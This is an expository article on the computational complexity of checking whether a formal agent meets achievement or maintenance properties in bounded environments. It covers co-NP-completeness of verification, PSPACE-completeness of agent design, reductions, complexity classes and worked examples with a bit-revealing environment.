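# The computational complexity of verifying an agent's behaviour in a bounded environment

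## Agents, environments, properties and the measure of difficulty

Agent verification is the task of deciding whether a given agent behaves as it should in a given environment, in every possible course of events. An agent is any rule or program that picks actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. The computational complexity of the task is the time and memory a computer needs for it, relative to the length of the input descriptions.

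If the environment is finite and every run ends, checking every possible run will always show whether the agent can fail. This is seldom practical, because the number of possible runs can double with every step. The main question is whether some better method avoids this doubling on every input and, if none does, how difficult the problem becomes.

Wooldridge (2000) began this line of work with a formal model of agents and two kinds of task for them, and Wooldridge and Dunne (2001), in *The Computational Complexity of Agent Verification*, studied the problem of checking a given agent. Their model left some details unresolved. Stewart resolved most of them in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*, and the revised model is the one to work with.

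### The model

An environment consists of a finite set E of states, a start state e₀, a finite set A of actions and a next-state rule τ. A run is an alternating sequence of states and actions (e₀, a₁, e₁, …, aₘ, eₘ), and its length m is the number of actions. Given a run r and an action a, the rule returns τ(r, a), the set of states that may come next. The model assigns no probabilities to these states, so a check has to allow for all of them.

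The environment's rule takes the whole run as input, whereas in many computer science models it takes only the current state and action. *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003) gives the example of an environment in which no action may occur twice, so what is possible in a state depends on how the agent got there. A history-dependent environment like this can have only three or four states and still behave in very complicated ways, because the rule itself can be complicated.

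An agent is a function σ from runs to actions. It is deterministic, so all the uncertainty comes from the environment. The agent and environment together generate runs step by step. The sequence (e₀) is a run, and if r is a run, σ(r) = a and e belongs to τ(r, a), then r followed by a and e is also a run. A run is complete if it cannot be extended.

Stewart also lets an agent stop at any time, so an agent that stops immediately trivially satisfies any requirement to avoid bad states, unless it starts in one. Laurence and colleagues allow an agent to stop only when no action leads to a next state. Their rule is the better one to adopt, with the addition that stopping early counts as failure.

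A table of τ with a line for every run would be astronomically long, so the description given to a computer contains a program that computes τ. This program must run in polynomial time, or a single step could take longer than the rest of the computation. Polynomial time means that on inputs of length n the program takes at most nᵏ + k steps, for some fixed k. But no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program runs in polynomial time. Stewart cites Rice's theorem, a general result on what algorithms cannot determine about programs, but there is also a short direct proof. For any program M, let M′ be a program that, on an input of length n, simulates M for n steps, then runs for another 2ⁿ steps if M has halted and stops otherwise. M′ runs in polynomial time exactly when M never halts, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

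Stewart's remedy is to pair the program with a number k, which sets a clock. Any computation that runs past nᵏ + k steps halts and counts as a rejection. Every polynomial-time program finishes within this limit for some k, and inspecting the pair is enough to confirm that the description is valid.

A bounded environment also includes a whole number b, and every run in it stops after at most b actions. The size of the environment is |E| + |A| + |τ| + b, where |τ| is the length of the program. The bound counts at its full value, so a bound of one million adds one million to the size, although it can be written in seven digits. Simulating one run therefore takes time polynomial in the size of the description, however many runs there are. An earlier formulation asked for runs of length "polynomial" in the number of states and actions. Stewart remarks that this makes no sense, since any single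 number lies below some polynomial. Laurence and colleagues usually fix the bound at |E| × |A|. Work on decision processes calls a system with a definite limit on its steps "finite-horizon". *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) follows that usage, but warns that in formal verification the same word usually means finite without a fixed limit.

Without some bound, verification is undecidable. Suppose that, on a run of length m, the next-state rule simulates a program M for m steps and moves to a bad state if M has halted. If only one action is available, the run avoids the bad state forever exactly when M never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every M.

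A property is a condition on complete runs. An agent satisfies an achievement property if every complete run contains at least one state from a set G of goal states. Stewart's example is a search for data on the Internet, which should report fairly soon whether the data exist. An agent satisfies a maintenance property if no run enters any state from a set B of bad states. For example, a web crawler must never access data for which it has no clearance.

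### An environment that reveals bits

A small environment, useful as an example throughout, reveals n bits one at a time, after which the agent answers "accept" or "reject". Each bit can be 0 or 1 regardless of the earlier bits. Accepting leads to a goal state and rejecting to a bad state. The model has five states (start, 0, 1, goal, bad) and three actions (next, accept, reject). Until n bits have been revealed, the only available action is "next", which leads to 0 or 1. After that, only "accept" and "reject" are available. Every complete run has n + 1 actions, so b = n + 1. The environment is history-dependent because the available actions depend on the number of bits revealed so far, which the current state alone does not determine.

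Take n = 3 and an agent that accepts when at least one bit is 1. There are eight complete runs:

| Bits | Answer | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | reject | bad |
| 001 | accept | goal |
| 010 | accept | goal |
| 011 | accept | goal |
| 100 | accept | goal |
| 101 | accept | goal |
| 110 | accept | goal |
| 111 | accept | goal |

The full run for 011 is (start, next, 0, next, 1, next, 1, accept, goal). The agent succeeds on seven runs and fails on 000, so it has neither the achievement property with G = {goal} nor the maintenance property with B = {bad}.

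With n bits there are 2ⁿ runs. A computer that checks a billion runs per second needs about 13 days for n = 50 and about 40 trillion years for n = 100. We don't need to check every run for this agent, because we can see the failure from its rule. But when an agent's answer depends on the bits through a long, complicated formula, there is no obvious shortcut.

### Problems, reductions and completeness

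Complexity theory deals with decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions that can be asked of infinitely many inputs. "Does this agent have this property in this environment?" is a decision problem. An algorithm's running time is a function t(n), the longest time the algorithm takes on any input of size n. This is a worst-case measure, so a single input among billions can determine its value.

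A reduction compares two problems through an easily computed translation that turns inputs of one into inputs of the other and preserves the answer. Suppose the question is whether a social network contains k people who are all friends with one another. If we swap friends and strangers throughout the network, the question becomes whether the new network contains k people who are all strangers. Any fast method for the second problem therefore gives a fast method for the first. Stewart requires the translation to run in logarithmic memory, which is room for a fixed number of counters and pointers into the input. This limit is stricter than polynomial time, and it matters for easy problems because a polynomial-time translation could solve them outright and then output any input with the same answer, which would make the comparison worthless.

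A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. Membership means that the problem can be solved within the class's limits on time or memory, and the reductions mean that a method needing substantially less would work for the entire class.

### The classes

In the table, "guessing" means that the algorithm can branch freely and returns "yes" if at least one branch does. For the two "co-" classes, every branch must return "yes".

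| Class | What defines it | A question in the class |
|---|---|---|
| NL | guessing, with logarithmic memory | Is there a route from a to b in this network of one-way streets? |
| P | polynomial time | Does this logic circuit output 1 on this input? |
| NP | every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time program can check | Does this network contain k people who are all friends? |
| co-NP | every "no" has such a proof | Is this formula true for all values of its variables? |
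| Σ₂ | "there exists x such that for all y", then a polynomial-time check | Can one fix half the variables of this formula so that it holds whatever the other half are? |
| Π₂ | "for all x there exists y", then a polynomial-time check | Whatever the first half are, can one choose the other half to make the formula true? |
| PSPACE | polynomial memory | Is this formula true if "there exists" and "for all" alternate over all its variables? |
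| EXPTIME | time 2 to a polynomial | Does this program accept within T steps, with T in ordinary digits? |
| NEXPTIME | guessing, with exponential time | Does some sequence of guesses lead this program to accept within T steps? |
| co-NEXPTIME | the same with "every" for "some" | Does every sequence of guesses lead it to accept within T steps? |
| EXPSPACE | memory 2 to a polynomial | Does this program accept within S memory cells, with S in ordinary digits? |

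Σ₂ and Π₂ form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each further alternation of "there exists" and "for all", always over strings of polynomial length, adds a level. The University of Waterloo's lecture notes *Polynomial Hierarchy* identify Σ₁ with NP and Π₁ with co-NP. They also place the problem of deciding whether the largest clique (group of mutual friends) has exactly k members in both Σ₂ and Π₂. The answer is yes if there exists a clique of k members and every group of k + 1 fails to be a clique. Neither condition depends on the other, so the two quantifiers can come in either order.

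The quantifiers can be read as moves in a game. "There exists" is a move by a player who wants the answer to be yes, and "for all" is a move by an opponent. A fixed level of the hierarchy allows a fixed number of turns. If the number of turns can grow with the input, the resulting class equals PSPACE, an equality that Obiedkov (2025) reviews in *The Polynomial Hierarchy*. One half of the proof uses a search through the tree of possible games that keeps only the current line of play in memory. That line has polynomial length even if the tree is exponentially large. Stewart reads the interaction of agent and environment as such a game, in which the environment makes the agent's task as difficult as possible.

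Guessing adds little power when memory is the limited resource. By Savitch's theorem, any algorithm that guesses and uses s(n) memory can be replaced by one that doesn't guess and uses about s(n)² memory. To test whether a computation can get from one configuration to another in 2ʲ steps, the new algorithm tries every possible halfway configuration and tests the two halves in turn, using the same memory for both. The nesting is about s(n) levels deep, and each level stores one configuration of size s(n). PSPACE and EXPSPACE therefore stay the same when guessing is allowed, so the class that Stewart's results call NEXPSPACE is EXPSPACE. Immerman and Szelepcsényi independently proved that classes combining guessing with a memory limit are closed under swapping "yes" and "no" answers, a result that Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) counts among the staples of an introductory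 course. It follows that NL equals coNL, although NP is not known to equal coNP.

### What has a proof and what does not

Each class in the chain NL, P, NP, Σ₂, PSPACE, EXPTIME, NEXPTIME, EXPSPACE contains the one before it. Each "co-" class has the same place in the chain as the class it is named after, and Π₂ has the same place as Σ₂.

The proved separations are between classes far apart: P differs from EXPTIME, NP from NEXPTIME, NL from PSPACE, and PSPACE from EXPSPACE. These follow from the hierarchy theorems, which show that more problems can be solved with substantially more time or memory. The proof for P and EXPTIME uses an algorithm D that takes the text of a program, runs the program on that text for 2ⁿ steps, and returns the opposite answer. D runs in exponential time. A polynomial-time program that solved the same problem would have to return the opposite of its own answer when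 run on its own text (padded, if necessary, so that the program finishes within 2ⁿ steps).

NL and PSPACE differ, so at least one of the inclusions between them must be strict, but nobody knows which. The most famous of these open questions is whether P equals NP. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate it with a Sudoku, which takes effort to solve but seconds to check, and report that most computer scientists believe the classes differ. The question was still open in early December 2026. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P and NP are different and that no proof will come in Fortnow's lifetime, "by man or machine". Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, also believes they differ, but Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson's feeling that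 a proof "is not far".

Two results from autumn 2026 bear on this, though neither settles it. In October OpenAI published a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis held that deciding whether a formula with n variables and three terms per clause can be made true (the satisfiability problem) takes time at least 2 to a constant multiple of n. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm reduces the exponent to roughly n log log n / √(log n). This exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n, but the running time still grows much faster than any polynomial. The method gives no new results for NP problems such as the travelling salesman. Completeness results still hold, but we can no longer infer that a problem takes time 2 to a multiple of n because it is NP-complete.

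Then in November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP differs from VNP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this is an analogue of P versus NP for polynomials and for circuits that only add and multiply. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson reports that his confidence that P differs from NP fell from 97 to 95 per cent after the first result and rose to 96 after the second.

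The hardness results for problems about agents differ in strength. An EXPTIME-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. A problem complete for NP or co-NP has none unless P equals NP, and a PSPACE-complete problem has none unless P equals PSPACE. Almost everyone believes both equalities are false, but nobody has proved it.

### How to read a worst-case result

A hardness result concerns whole families of inputs. Any single input is trivially easy, because some program has the right answer built in. If a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, every correct algorithm for it exceeds every polynomial bound on infinitely many inputs. The result doesn't show how common such inputs are or whether they arise in practice.

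Stewart is more pessimistic, taking NP-completeness to mean essentially that general instances can't be solved in practice even at moderate sizes. Stewart grants that programs for satisfiability often cope, but describes PSPACE-complete problems as "out of the reach of such heuristic methods". That is too strong, because nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and completeness does not determine how hard typical inputs are. By 2025 Fortnow was calling NP-completeness a starting point for trying other approaches, since existing tools solve many practical instances of satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem. A better worst-case bound may not help in practice either. The new satisfiability algorithm's bound is a historic improvement, but Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm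 will never beat the solvers already in use.

Polynomial upper bounds also need careful interpretation, because the exponent can be too large for the algorithm to be practical. Searching n people for a group of exactly 300 friends by trying every group takes time of the order of n³⁰⁰, which is polynomial but unusable. However, an upper bound holds for every input, including one chosen by an adversary, and no benchmark can guarantee this. Adversarial inputs are often the ones of interest when checking an agent's behaviour.

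### The two questions

Write C(σ, Env) for the set of complete runs of an agent σ in a bounded environment Env, and φ(r) for "the run r satisfies the property φ". The verification problem takes an agent, an environment and a property as input, and the question is whether

∀r ∈ C(σ, Env): φ(r).

The agent comes as a clocked program, like the next-state rule, and its length counts towards the size of the input. The design problem, also called synthesis or realizability, takes only the environment and the property, and the question is whether

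∃σ ∀r ∈ C(σ, Env): φ(r).

The verification problem and the design problem can have different answers in the same environment. For example, if there are three bits and the agent accepts when at least one bit is 1, the answer to the verification problem is no, because the agent does not reach the goal on the run for 000. The answer to the design problem is yes, because an agent that always accepts reaches the goal on every run.

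The second formula does not by itself put the problem in Σ₂, although it has a similar form. In Σ₂ both quantifiers range over strings of polynomial length, whereas here σ may be any function from runs to actions. In the bit-revealing environment, a full table for σ has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 entries, one for each sequence of bits the agent might have seen when it has to act.

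## How hard it is to check a given agent

Wooldridge and Dunne wrote the first paper on the complexity of verifying an agent's behaviour in a bounded environment. Verification is co-NP-complete for achievement and maintenance properties. Every faulty agent has a short counterexample, but finding one can be as hard as finding values that make an arbitrary logical formula false. The problem is even harder if a single run is difficult to judge, and much easier if the environment is deterministic.

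### Replaying a counterexample

If an agent lacks an achievement property, at least one of its complete runs contains no goal state, and any such run is a counterexample. A counterexample contains at most b actions and b + 1 states. The input size includes the full value of b, so the length of a counterexample is polynomial in the input size.

Anyone can check a supposed counterexample by replaying it. Starting with (e₀), they run the agent's program to see whether it picks the first action on the list, then run the program for τ to see whether the listed state is among the possible next states, and repeat both steps to the end of the list. If any of these comparisons fails, the list is not a run of this agent in this environment and proves nothing. They must also confirm that the run is complete and contains no goal state.

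A counterexample to a maintenance property is a run that enters a bad state, and the run can end there. A run in which the agent stops while some action is still available is also a counterexample, since stopping early is a failure.

Take the bit-revealing environment with n = 3 and write xᵢ for the i-th bit. Suppose the agent accepts exactly when the formula

(x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃) ∨ ¬x₃

is true, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The formula is true for seven of the eight combinations of bits and false for 101. The replay of the one failing run goes as follows.

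| Bits seen so far | Agent's action | Possible next states | State in the counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | next | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | next | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 10 | next | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 101 | reject | bad | bad |

The replay needs at most b calls to the agent's program and b calls to the program for τ. If the run has fewer than b actions, the checker must also try every action at the end to confirm that none was available. In Laurence and colleagues' version of the model, the program for τ takes one candidate state at a time and returns only "yes" or "no", so this last check takes |E| × |A| calls, which is still polynomial. Every "no" answer to the verification problem therefore has a short proof that a polynomial-time program can check, which puts the problem in co-NP.

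The argument depends on how the clock limits each call. In Stewart's model, the limit is nᵏ + k steps and the exponent k is part of the input, so a single call can take exponential time if k can grow with the rest of the input. Deciding whether a program accepts within T steps, with T written in ordinary digits, is EXPTIME-complete. If k is a suitable multiple of the number of digits in T, the next-state rule has enough time to simulate all T steps before the first move, then move to a goal state or a bad state depending on the result. Verification would therefore be EXPTIME-hard even with one action and one run.

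The remedy is to fix k once for all agents and environments, and the results below assume this. Checking an agent is still hard with k fixed, because Stewart's hardness results hold even for next-state rules that run in linear time.

### Hiding a formula in the agent

Membership in co-NP only puts an upper limit on how hard verification is. To prove that verification is at least as hard as every problem in co-NP, we can start from the tautology problem, which is deciding whether a given formula ψ is true for all values of its variables. This problem is co-NP-complete because ψ is a tautology exactly when ¬ψ is unsatisfiable, and satisfiability is NP-complete.

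Given a formula ψ with n variables, take the bit-revealing environment with n bits and the goal set {goal}. The agent picks "next" until it has seen all n bits, then evaluates ψ on them, accepting if ψ is true and rejecting otherwise. Each assignment of values to the variables corresponds to exactly one complete run, which reaches the goal exactly when ψ is true for those values. The agent therefore has the achievement property if and only if ψ is a tautology. The same construction works for the maintenance property with B = {bad}, because every complete run ends in either goal or bad.

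The translation from ψ to this agent and environment can be computed in logarithmic memory, since it only copies ψ into a standard program and sets a counter to n. If ψ is much longer than n, the agent might run out of time on its last move, because its time limit depends on the length of the run so far. In that case the environment reveals extra bits, which the agent ignores, until the run is at least as long as ψ.

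The person checking this agent has its complete program and can quickly work out its action on any run. The difficulty comes from the number of situations the agent may face, so a more readable program would not make the problem easier in general.

### Hiding the formula in the environment

The formula can instead go into the next-state rule. A single action, "submit", replaces "accept" and "reject". When the agent submits, the rule evaluates ψ on the bits recorded during the run and moves the environment to the goal if ψ is true and to the bad state otherwise. The agent's program is now trivial, since it only picks "next" n times and then "submit", but deciding whether it always succeeds is still the tautology problem.

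Laurence and colleagues use an environment of this kind in a proof about designing agents. The agent sets half of a formula's variables and the environment sets the other half. A final action called "eval" then leads to one of two states, depending on the formula's value. The design problem is to decide whether some agent can make the formula true whatever the environment does. For a given agent, that agent's half of the variables is fixed, so we only have to decide whether the remaining formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true however the environment sets the other half.

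Stewart gives a proof that does not use formulas. For any problem in co-NP, there is by definition a polynomial-time program that can branch freely and for which the answer is "yes" exactly when every branch accepts. We can assume that each step has at most two continuations, left and right. The environment has a single action, which advances the program by one step, and its state records whether the computation went left, went right or has accepted. Given the run so far, the next-state rule follows the recorded turns through the program and returns the possible next states. Every complete run reaches the accepting state exactly when every branch of the program accepts.

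When only one action is available, only one agent is worth considering, so the verification and design problems are the same. This single-action problem is co-NP-complete with as few as three states.

If the environment can respond in many different ways, simplifying only the agent's program or only the environment's does not make verification tractable. The problem is still co-NP-complete when the environment only reveals bits but agents can be complicated, or when the agent is very simple but the environment has a complicated next-state rule.

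### Why a proof of correctness may be long

Anyone can check a counterexample quickly, however long it took to find. Proof that an agent is correct isn't guaranteed to be as quick to check, and in the worst case the obvious evidence is a list of all 2ⁿ runs.

Many correct agents have short proofs. In the original bit-revealing environment, for example, one sentence is enough to prove that an agent that always accepts must reach the goal. It is harder to determine whether some proof system has a short proof for every correct agent. A proof system here is a polynomial-time program that takes an agent, an environment, a property and a text, and accepts the text only if the agent has the property. If some system had a polynomial-length proof for every correct agent, verification would be in NP. Because verification is co-NP-complete, NP would then equal co-NP. Conversely, if NP equals co-NP,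 such a system exists. Most complexity theorists believe the classes differ. Proving this would also prove that P differs from NP, so it is at least as hard.

For particular proof systems, we know that some correct agents have no short proofs. One such system is resolution, which repeatedly merges two clauses containing opposite forms of the same variable. Suppose the bits record which of n + 1 pigeons sit in which of n holes, and the agent accepts if some pigeon has no hole or two pigeons share one. The agent always accepts, because there are more pigeons than holes. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of this fact has length exponential in n, although a person can prove it in one line by counting the pigeons.

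This matters in practice because one way to check an agent is to use a satisfiability solver. Since verification is in co-NP, we can write a formula of polynomial length that is satisfiable exactly when a failing run exists. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they describe a failing run, which we can confirm by replaying it, without trusting the solver. If the solver reports that there are none, we have to either trust it or check its proof, which may be enormous. The core search method of most modern solvers produces proofs that resolution can simulate, so pigeonhole formulas are hard for these solvers too.

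A formula that describes failing runs usually needs variables for every step that the agent's program and the next-state rule compute, so it can have far more variables than the run has uncertain bits. If there are only a few uncertain bits, trying every run may be faster than using a formula.

Another common way to prove an agent correct is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, stays true after every step and excludes the bad states. A good invariant can save a lot of work, but a short invariant does not always give a short proof, because someone still has to check that every step the agent can take preserves it, and this is again a claim about all runs. For example, "there has been no bad state so far" is a short condition, but deciding whether every step preserves it is the original maintenance problem.

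Deciding whether a counterexample exists and finding one are about equally hard. Suppose we had a fast method for deciding, and used it to learn that some agent has a counterexample. We could change the next-state rule so that the first response is always one particular state, and check again. For at least one choice of state, a counterexample still exists. We keep that state and repeat for the next response. After at most b × |E| checks, the states we have kept form a failing run.

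### When a single run is hard to judge

We can judge a run for an achievement or maintenance property by looking through its states. Other properties take more work. Suppose an agent accepts or declines delivery orders during the day, and in the evening all the accepted parcels must fit into the company's vans. The run records the parcels, so judging it means deciding whether they can be packed, which is NP-complete. The agent is correct if for every possible day of orders there is a packing, which has the form of a Π₂ question.

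If an agent is faulty, we can still write a short list of the orders from a day on which it fails. But that list alone no longer proves the fault, because we also have to show that no packing works for those parcels, and that may have no short proof.

The complexity of verification depends on the order of the quantifiers. Suppose instead that an agent hands out keys in a bank, and no group of k employees may hold a complete set between them. Judging a run now means checking every group of k, which is co-NP-complete. Verification is still in co-NP, though, because "for every run and every group" is a single "for all". A run and a group together form one short counterexample, which we can check by replaying the run and counting the keys the group holds.

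The general rule is as follows, where u is at least 1.

| Difficulty of judging one run | Difficulty of verifying the agent |
|---|---|
| P | co-NP |
| Σᵤ | Πᵤ₊₁ |
| Πᵤ | Πᵤ |
| PSPACE | PSPACE |

The University of Waterloo notes also use Σ₀ for P, so the line for P is the same as the line for Σᵤ with u = 0.

The upper bounds come from restating the verification problem as whether every string r of polynomial length either satisfies the property or is not a complete run of the agent in the environment. Replaying r shows in polynomial time whether it is a complete run, so this check adds no quantifiers. The "for every r" adds a level to the hierarchy if the test for the property starts with "there exists", but merges with the test's first quantifier if that is "for all".

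For the matching lower bound in the Σᵤ case, start with a statement of the form

∀X ∃Y₁ ∀Y₂ … ψ,

where each letter stands for a group of variables and there are u + 1 groups in total. Deciding whether such statements are true is Πᵤ₊₁-complete. Let the environment reveal values for X while the agent does nothing but pick "next". The property is that the rest of the statement, from ∃Y₁ onwards, is true for the revealed values. The test for this property has u groups of quantifiers and starts with "there exists", so it is in Σᵤ. The agent has the property exactly when the whole statement is true.

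This lower bound applies to the family of all properties with tests in Σᵤ, but some properties in the family are easier to verify. For example, a property might ignore the run and require only that a given formula be satisfiable. Judging one run is then NP-complete. But the verdict is the same for every run, so verification is also NP-complete and does not rise to Π₂. Verification can reach the next level only if the hard part of the test depends on what happened during the run.

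Verifying an agent is at least as hard as judging a single run. Given a run r, we can build an environment whose next-state rule reads the states of r off a list, and an agent that reads off the actions. Then r is the only possible run, so checking the agent amounts to judging r. This argument works for every class in the table and proves the lower bounds for Πᵤ and PSPACE.

When testing a single run already needs PSPACE, having to test every run doesn't take the problem beyond PSPACE. An algorithm can test the possible runs in alphabetical order, reusing the same memory for each. This takes exponential time but only polynomial memory. The result also follows from the description of PSPACE in terms of games, which Obiedkov reviews, because a game of polynomial length still has polynomial length if the opponent gets an extra move at the start to choose the run. For example, an agent might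 set up positions in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. If the property requires that the first player can force a win, judging one position is PSPACE-complete, and so is verifying the agent.

This rule helps explain a remark in Stewart's introduction, which lists Wooldridge and Dunne's verification problem alongside several design problems and describes these basic problems as PSPACE-complete. The description fits verification when properties can be as hard to judge as the Hex example. It does not fit achievement and maintenance properties unless co-NP equals PSPACE, which almost nobody believes. Consistent with this, Stewart proves co-NP-completeness for environments with a single action, where design and verification are the same problem. Longer runs do not explain the PSPACE-complete description either, because exponentially long runs make the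 single-action case co-NEXPTIME-complete.

The two classifications are compatible, since every problem in co-NP is also in PSPACE. Polynomial memory is always enough to check whether an agent reaches a goal or avoids bad states. But for these properties, a faulty agent has a counterexample that anyone can check quickly, and calling the problem "PSPACE-complete" would leave this out.

### Deterministic environments

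If the next-state rule never returns more than one state, an agent has exactly one complete run. We can simulate that run for at most b actions and check the states it visits, which takes polynomial time for an achievement or maintenance property. Laurence and colleagues rely on this when they guess an agent for a deterministic environment and then check it. The agent with the hidden formula is also easy to check here, because the bits have fixed values and the agent evaluates the formula only once.

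When a property is harder to judge, verifying the agent is as hard as judging that one run. If the delivery company knows every order in advance, checking its agent is an NP problem, because it only requires finding a packing for a known list of parcels.

For achievement and maintenance properties, the deterministic version is P-complete. One proof uses a run to evaluate a logic circuit. The gates are listed so that each one is either a constant or depends only on earlier gates. The m-th use of the only action, "next", leads to state 0 or 1 according to the value of gate m, which the next-state rule computes from the earlier values in the run. After the last gate, the environment moves to the goal if the output is 1 and to the bad state if it is 0. The agent therefore succeeds exactly when the circuit outputs 1, and deciding whether it does is P-complete. Stewart obtains the same result by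 putting a program without branching into the one-action construction.

P-completeness is a much milder kind of hardness than co-NP-completeness, because P-complete problems can always be solved in polynomial time. But most complexity theorists expect that they cannot be solved in logarithmic memory, or sped up dramatically by dividing the work among many processors. This suggests that there is no general way to skip steps, so in the circuit example, a checker would have to work through the gates more or less in order.

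A small amount of uncertainty is also manageable. If each run has at most d points where the environment has a choice, with two options at each, there are at most 2ᵈ complete runs. Twenty such points give about a million runs, which a computer can simulate one by one if each is reasonably short. Verification still takes polynomial time if d grows at most logarithmically with the input's size. The hardness proof uses many more choices, one for every variable of the formula.

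### Asking for one successful run

A weaker requirement is that at least one run succeeds. In symbols, the question is whether

∃r ∈ C(σ, Env): φ(r).

Stewart calls problems of this kind "optimistic". The requirement is too weak for an agent that has to be reliable, but checking it can reveal that an agent has no chance of success. The agent that accepts when at least one of three bits is 1 passes because seven of its eight runs reach the goal.

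For achievement properties, this version is NP-complete. A successful run is a short proof of a "yes" answer, and we can check it with the same replay. The lower bound again uses the agent with the hidden formula, which has a successful run exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The earlier asymmetry is therefore reversed, because there is always a short proof when the agent can succeed, but there may be none when it always fails.

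If an agent never stops early, it has a run that reaches G exactly when it violates the maintenance property with G as the set of bad states. A program that searches for runs that reach a bad state can therefore also search for successful runs.

The rule about judging a single run is also reversed. "There exists a run" merges with a test that starts with "there exists", but adds a level to a test that starts with "for all". To show that the delivery agent has at least one day on which the parcels fit, we only need to present the orders and a packing, so the question is in NP. For the bank, the question becomes whether there is a run after which no group of k employees holds a complete set of keys. This has the form of a Σ₂ question, and the run alone may not be a quickly checkable proof, because we still have to check that every group lacks a complete set.

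## Checking an agent compared with designing one

Checking whether a given agent satisfies an achievement or maintenance property is co-NP-complete. The design problem, deciding whether any suitable agent exists, is PSPACE-complete for the same properties and so is probably much harder. These results are for bounded environments in general. In some natural kinds of environment, designing a correct agent is easier than checking a given one.

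### Design as a game

Suppose an agent and its environment take turns setting the variables of a formula ψ. The agent sets x₁, the environment sets y₁, the agent sets x₂, and so on up to yₙ. The environment then moves to a goal state if ψ is true and to a bad state if it is false. To be sure of success, the agent needs a value for x₁ such that, for either value of y₁, there is a value for x₂ such that, for either value of y₂, and so on. A suitable agent therefore exists exactly when the statement

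∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … ∃xₙ ∀yₙ ψ

is true. Deciding whether such statements are true is PSPACE-complete, so the design problem is PSPACE-hard.

For example, if n = 2 and ψ is the condition that x₂ equals y₁, an agent can always succeed by copying y₁ into x₂. If it had to choose x₂ before seeing y₁, it would fail for one of the two values of y₁.

*Planning under LTL Environment Specifications* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2019) describes design as a contest between an agent strategy and an environment strategy, which fixes a response to every sequence of actions. The designer needs an agent strategy that produces a run with the property against every environment strategy. Every run of an agent arises from some environment strategy, so this is the same as requiring the property on all of the agent's runs.

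A recursive search solves the game in any bounded environment. Call a run r winning if an agent can still guarantee success after r. For an achievement property, there are three cases:

- If r contains a goal state, it is winning.
- If r contains no goal state and has fewer than b actions, it is winning when some available action a makes r followed by a and e winning for every e in τ(r, a).
- If r contains no goal state and already has b actions, it is not winning.

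A suitable agent exists exactly when the run (e₀) is winning. The search uses polynomial memory because it stores only the current run and its place in the list of options at each step. A similar search works for maintenance properties, so both problems are in PSPACE.

By the same recursion, if (e₀) is not winning, then for every first action the environment has a response that leads to another run that is not winning, and so on to the end. The evidence that no suitable agent exists is therefore a complete plan of responses that defeats every agent, whereas in verification a single failing run was enough for a "no" answer.

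### Why guessing an agent does not work

Guessing an agent and then checking it would put the design problem in Σ₂ if a short guess were always enough. But in the variable-setting game, the agent may need a different value of xᵢ for each of the 2ⁱ⁻¹ possible sequences of earlier y values, so a table of all its choices has 2ⁿ − 1 entries. Laurence and colleagues point out that in history-dependent environments generally, a successful agent's program may be exponentially long unless somebody finds a concise way to write it.

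An agent's length depends on the form we write it in. Suppose an environment reveals n bits and the agent must then repeat them in order. A finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of memory states, needs at least 2ⁿ states, because after the last bit it must distinguish all 2ⁿ possible sequences. A program that stores the bits in a list needs a few lines. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) gives an example in which the agent must go round a loop N times, take an exit, and start again. As a finite-state machine, this agent has N + 1 memory states, but an engineer would write it with one counter.

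If programs may be slow, a short winning program exists whenever a winning agent does. Before each move, the program can run the recursive search on the environment's description and pick an action from which a winning strategy still exists. This search can take exponential time per move, so replaying a run would no longer be quick, and the co-NP check would fail. Guess-and-check therefore needs a program that is both short and fast.

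Some environments probably have suitable agents, but none whose program is polynomial in both length and running time. If every environment with a suitable agent had one with such a program, the design problem would be in Σ₂. Because that problem is PSPACE-complete, PSPACE would then equal Σ₂ and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which few complexity theorists believe happens.

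### Stewart's proof from alternating machines

Wooldridge had already proved that design is PSPACE-complete. Stewart gave a new proof that also shows how few states and actions are needed for the result to hold. It starts from alternating Turing machines, which are programs with two kinds of branching point. The program accepts at an existential point if at least one continuation accepts, and at a universal point only if all of them do. The problems these machines can solve in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE.

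Given a machine M and an input, Stewart first adds dummy steps so that existential and universal points alternate, beginning and ending with an existential one. The environment is like the one in Stewart's co-NP proof, with the same three states but two actions instead of one. The agent can therefore pick the left or right continuation at each existential point, while the environment picks at the universal points.

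The next-state rule replays M along the run so far, then takes the turn the agent has just chosen, which leads to a universal point. It returns the states for that point's continuations. The goal is the accepting state, and the bound b is a constant multiple of M's running time.

An agent in this environment chooses one continuation at every existential point it can reach. Its runs are the remaining paths, one for each combination of choices at the universal points. M accepts its input exactly when some agent's paths all end in acceptance. The translation is easy to compute because it only copies M and the input into a fixed simulation program. Stewart notes that the earlier proof overlooked the need to produce the next-state rule as a program.

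### Few states and few actions

This proof allowed Stewart to classify design for achievement properties by the number of states and actions.

| States | Actions | Design problem | What an algorithm has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2 or more | PSPACE-complete | search the whole game |
| 2 | 2 or more | NP-complete | guess one list of actions |
| 3 or more | 1 | co-NP-complete | check the only agent |
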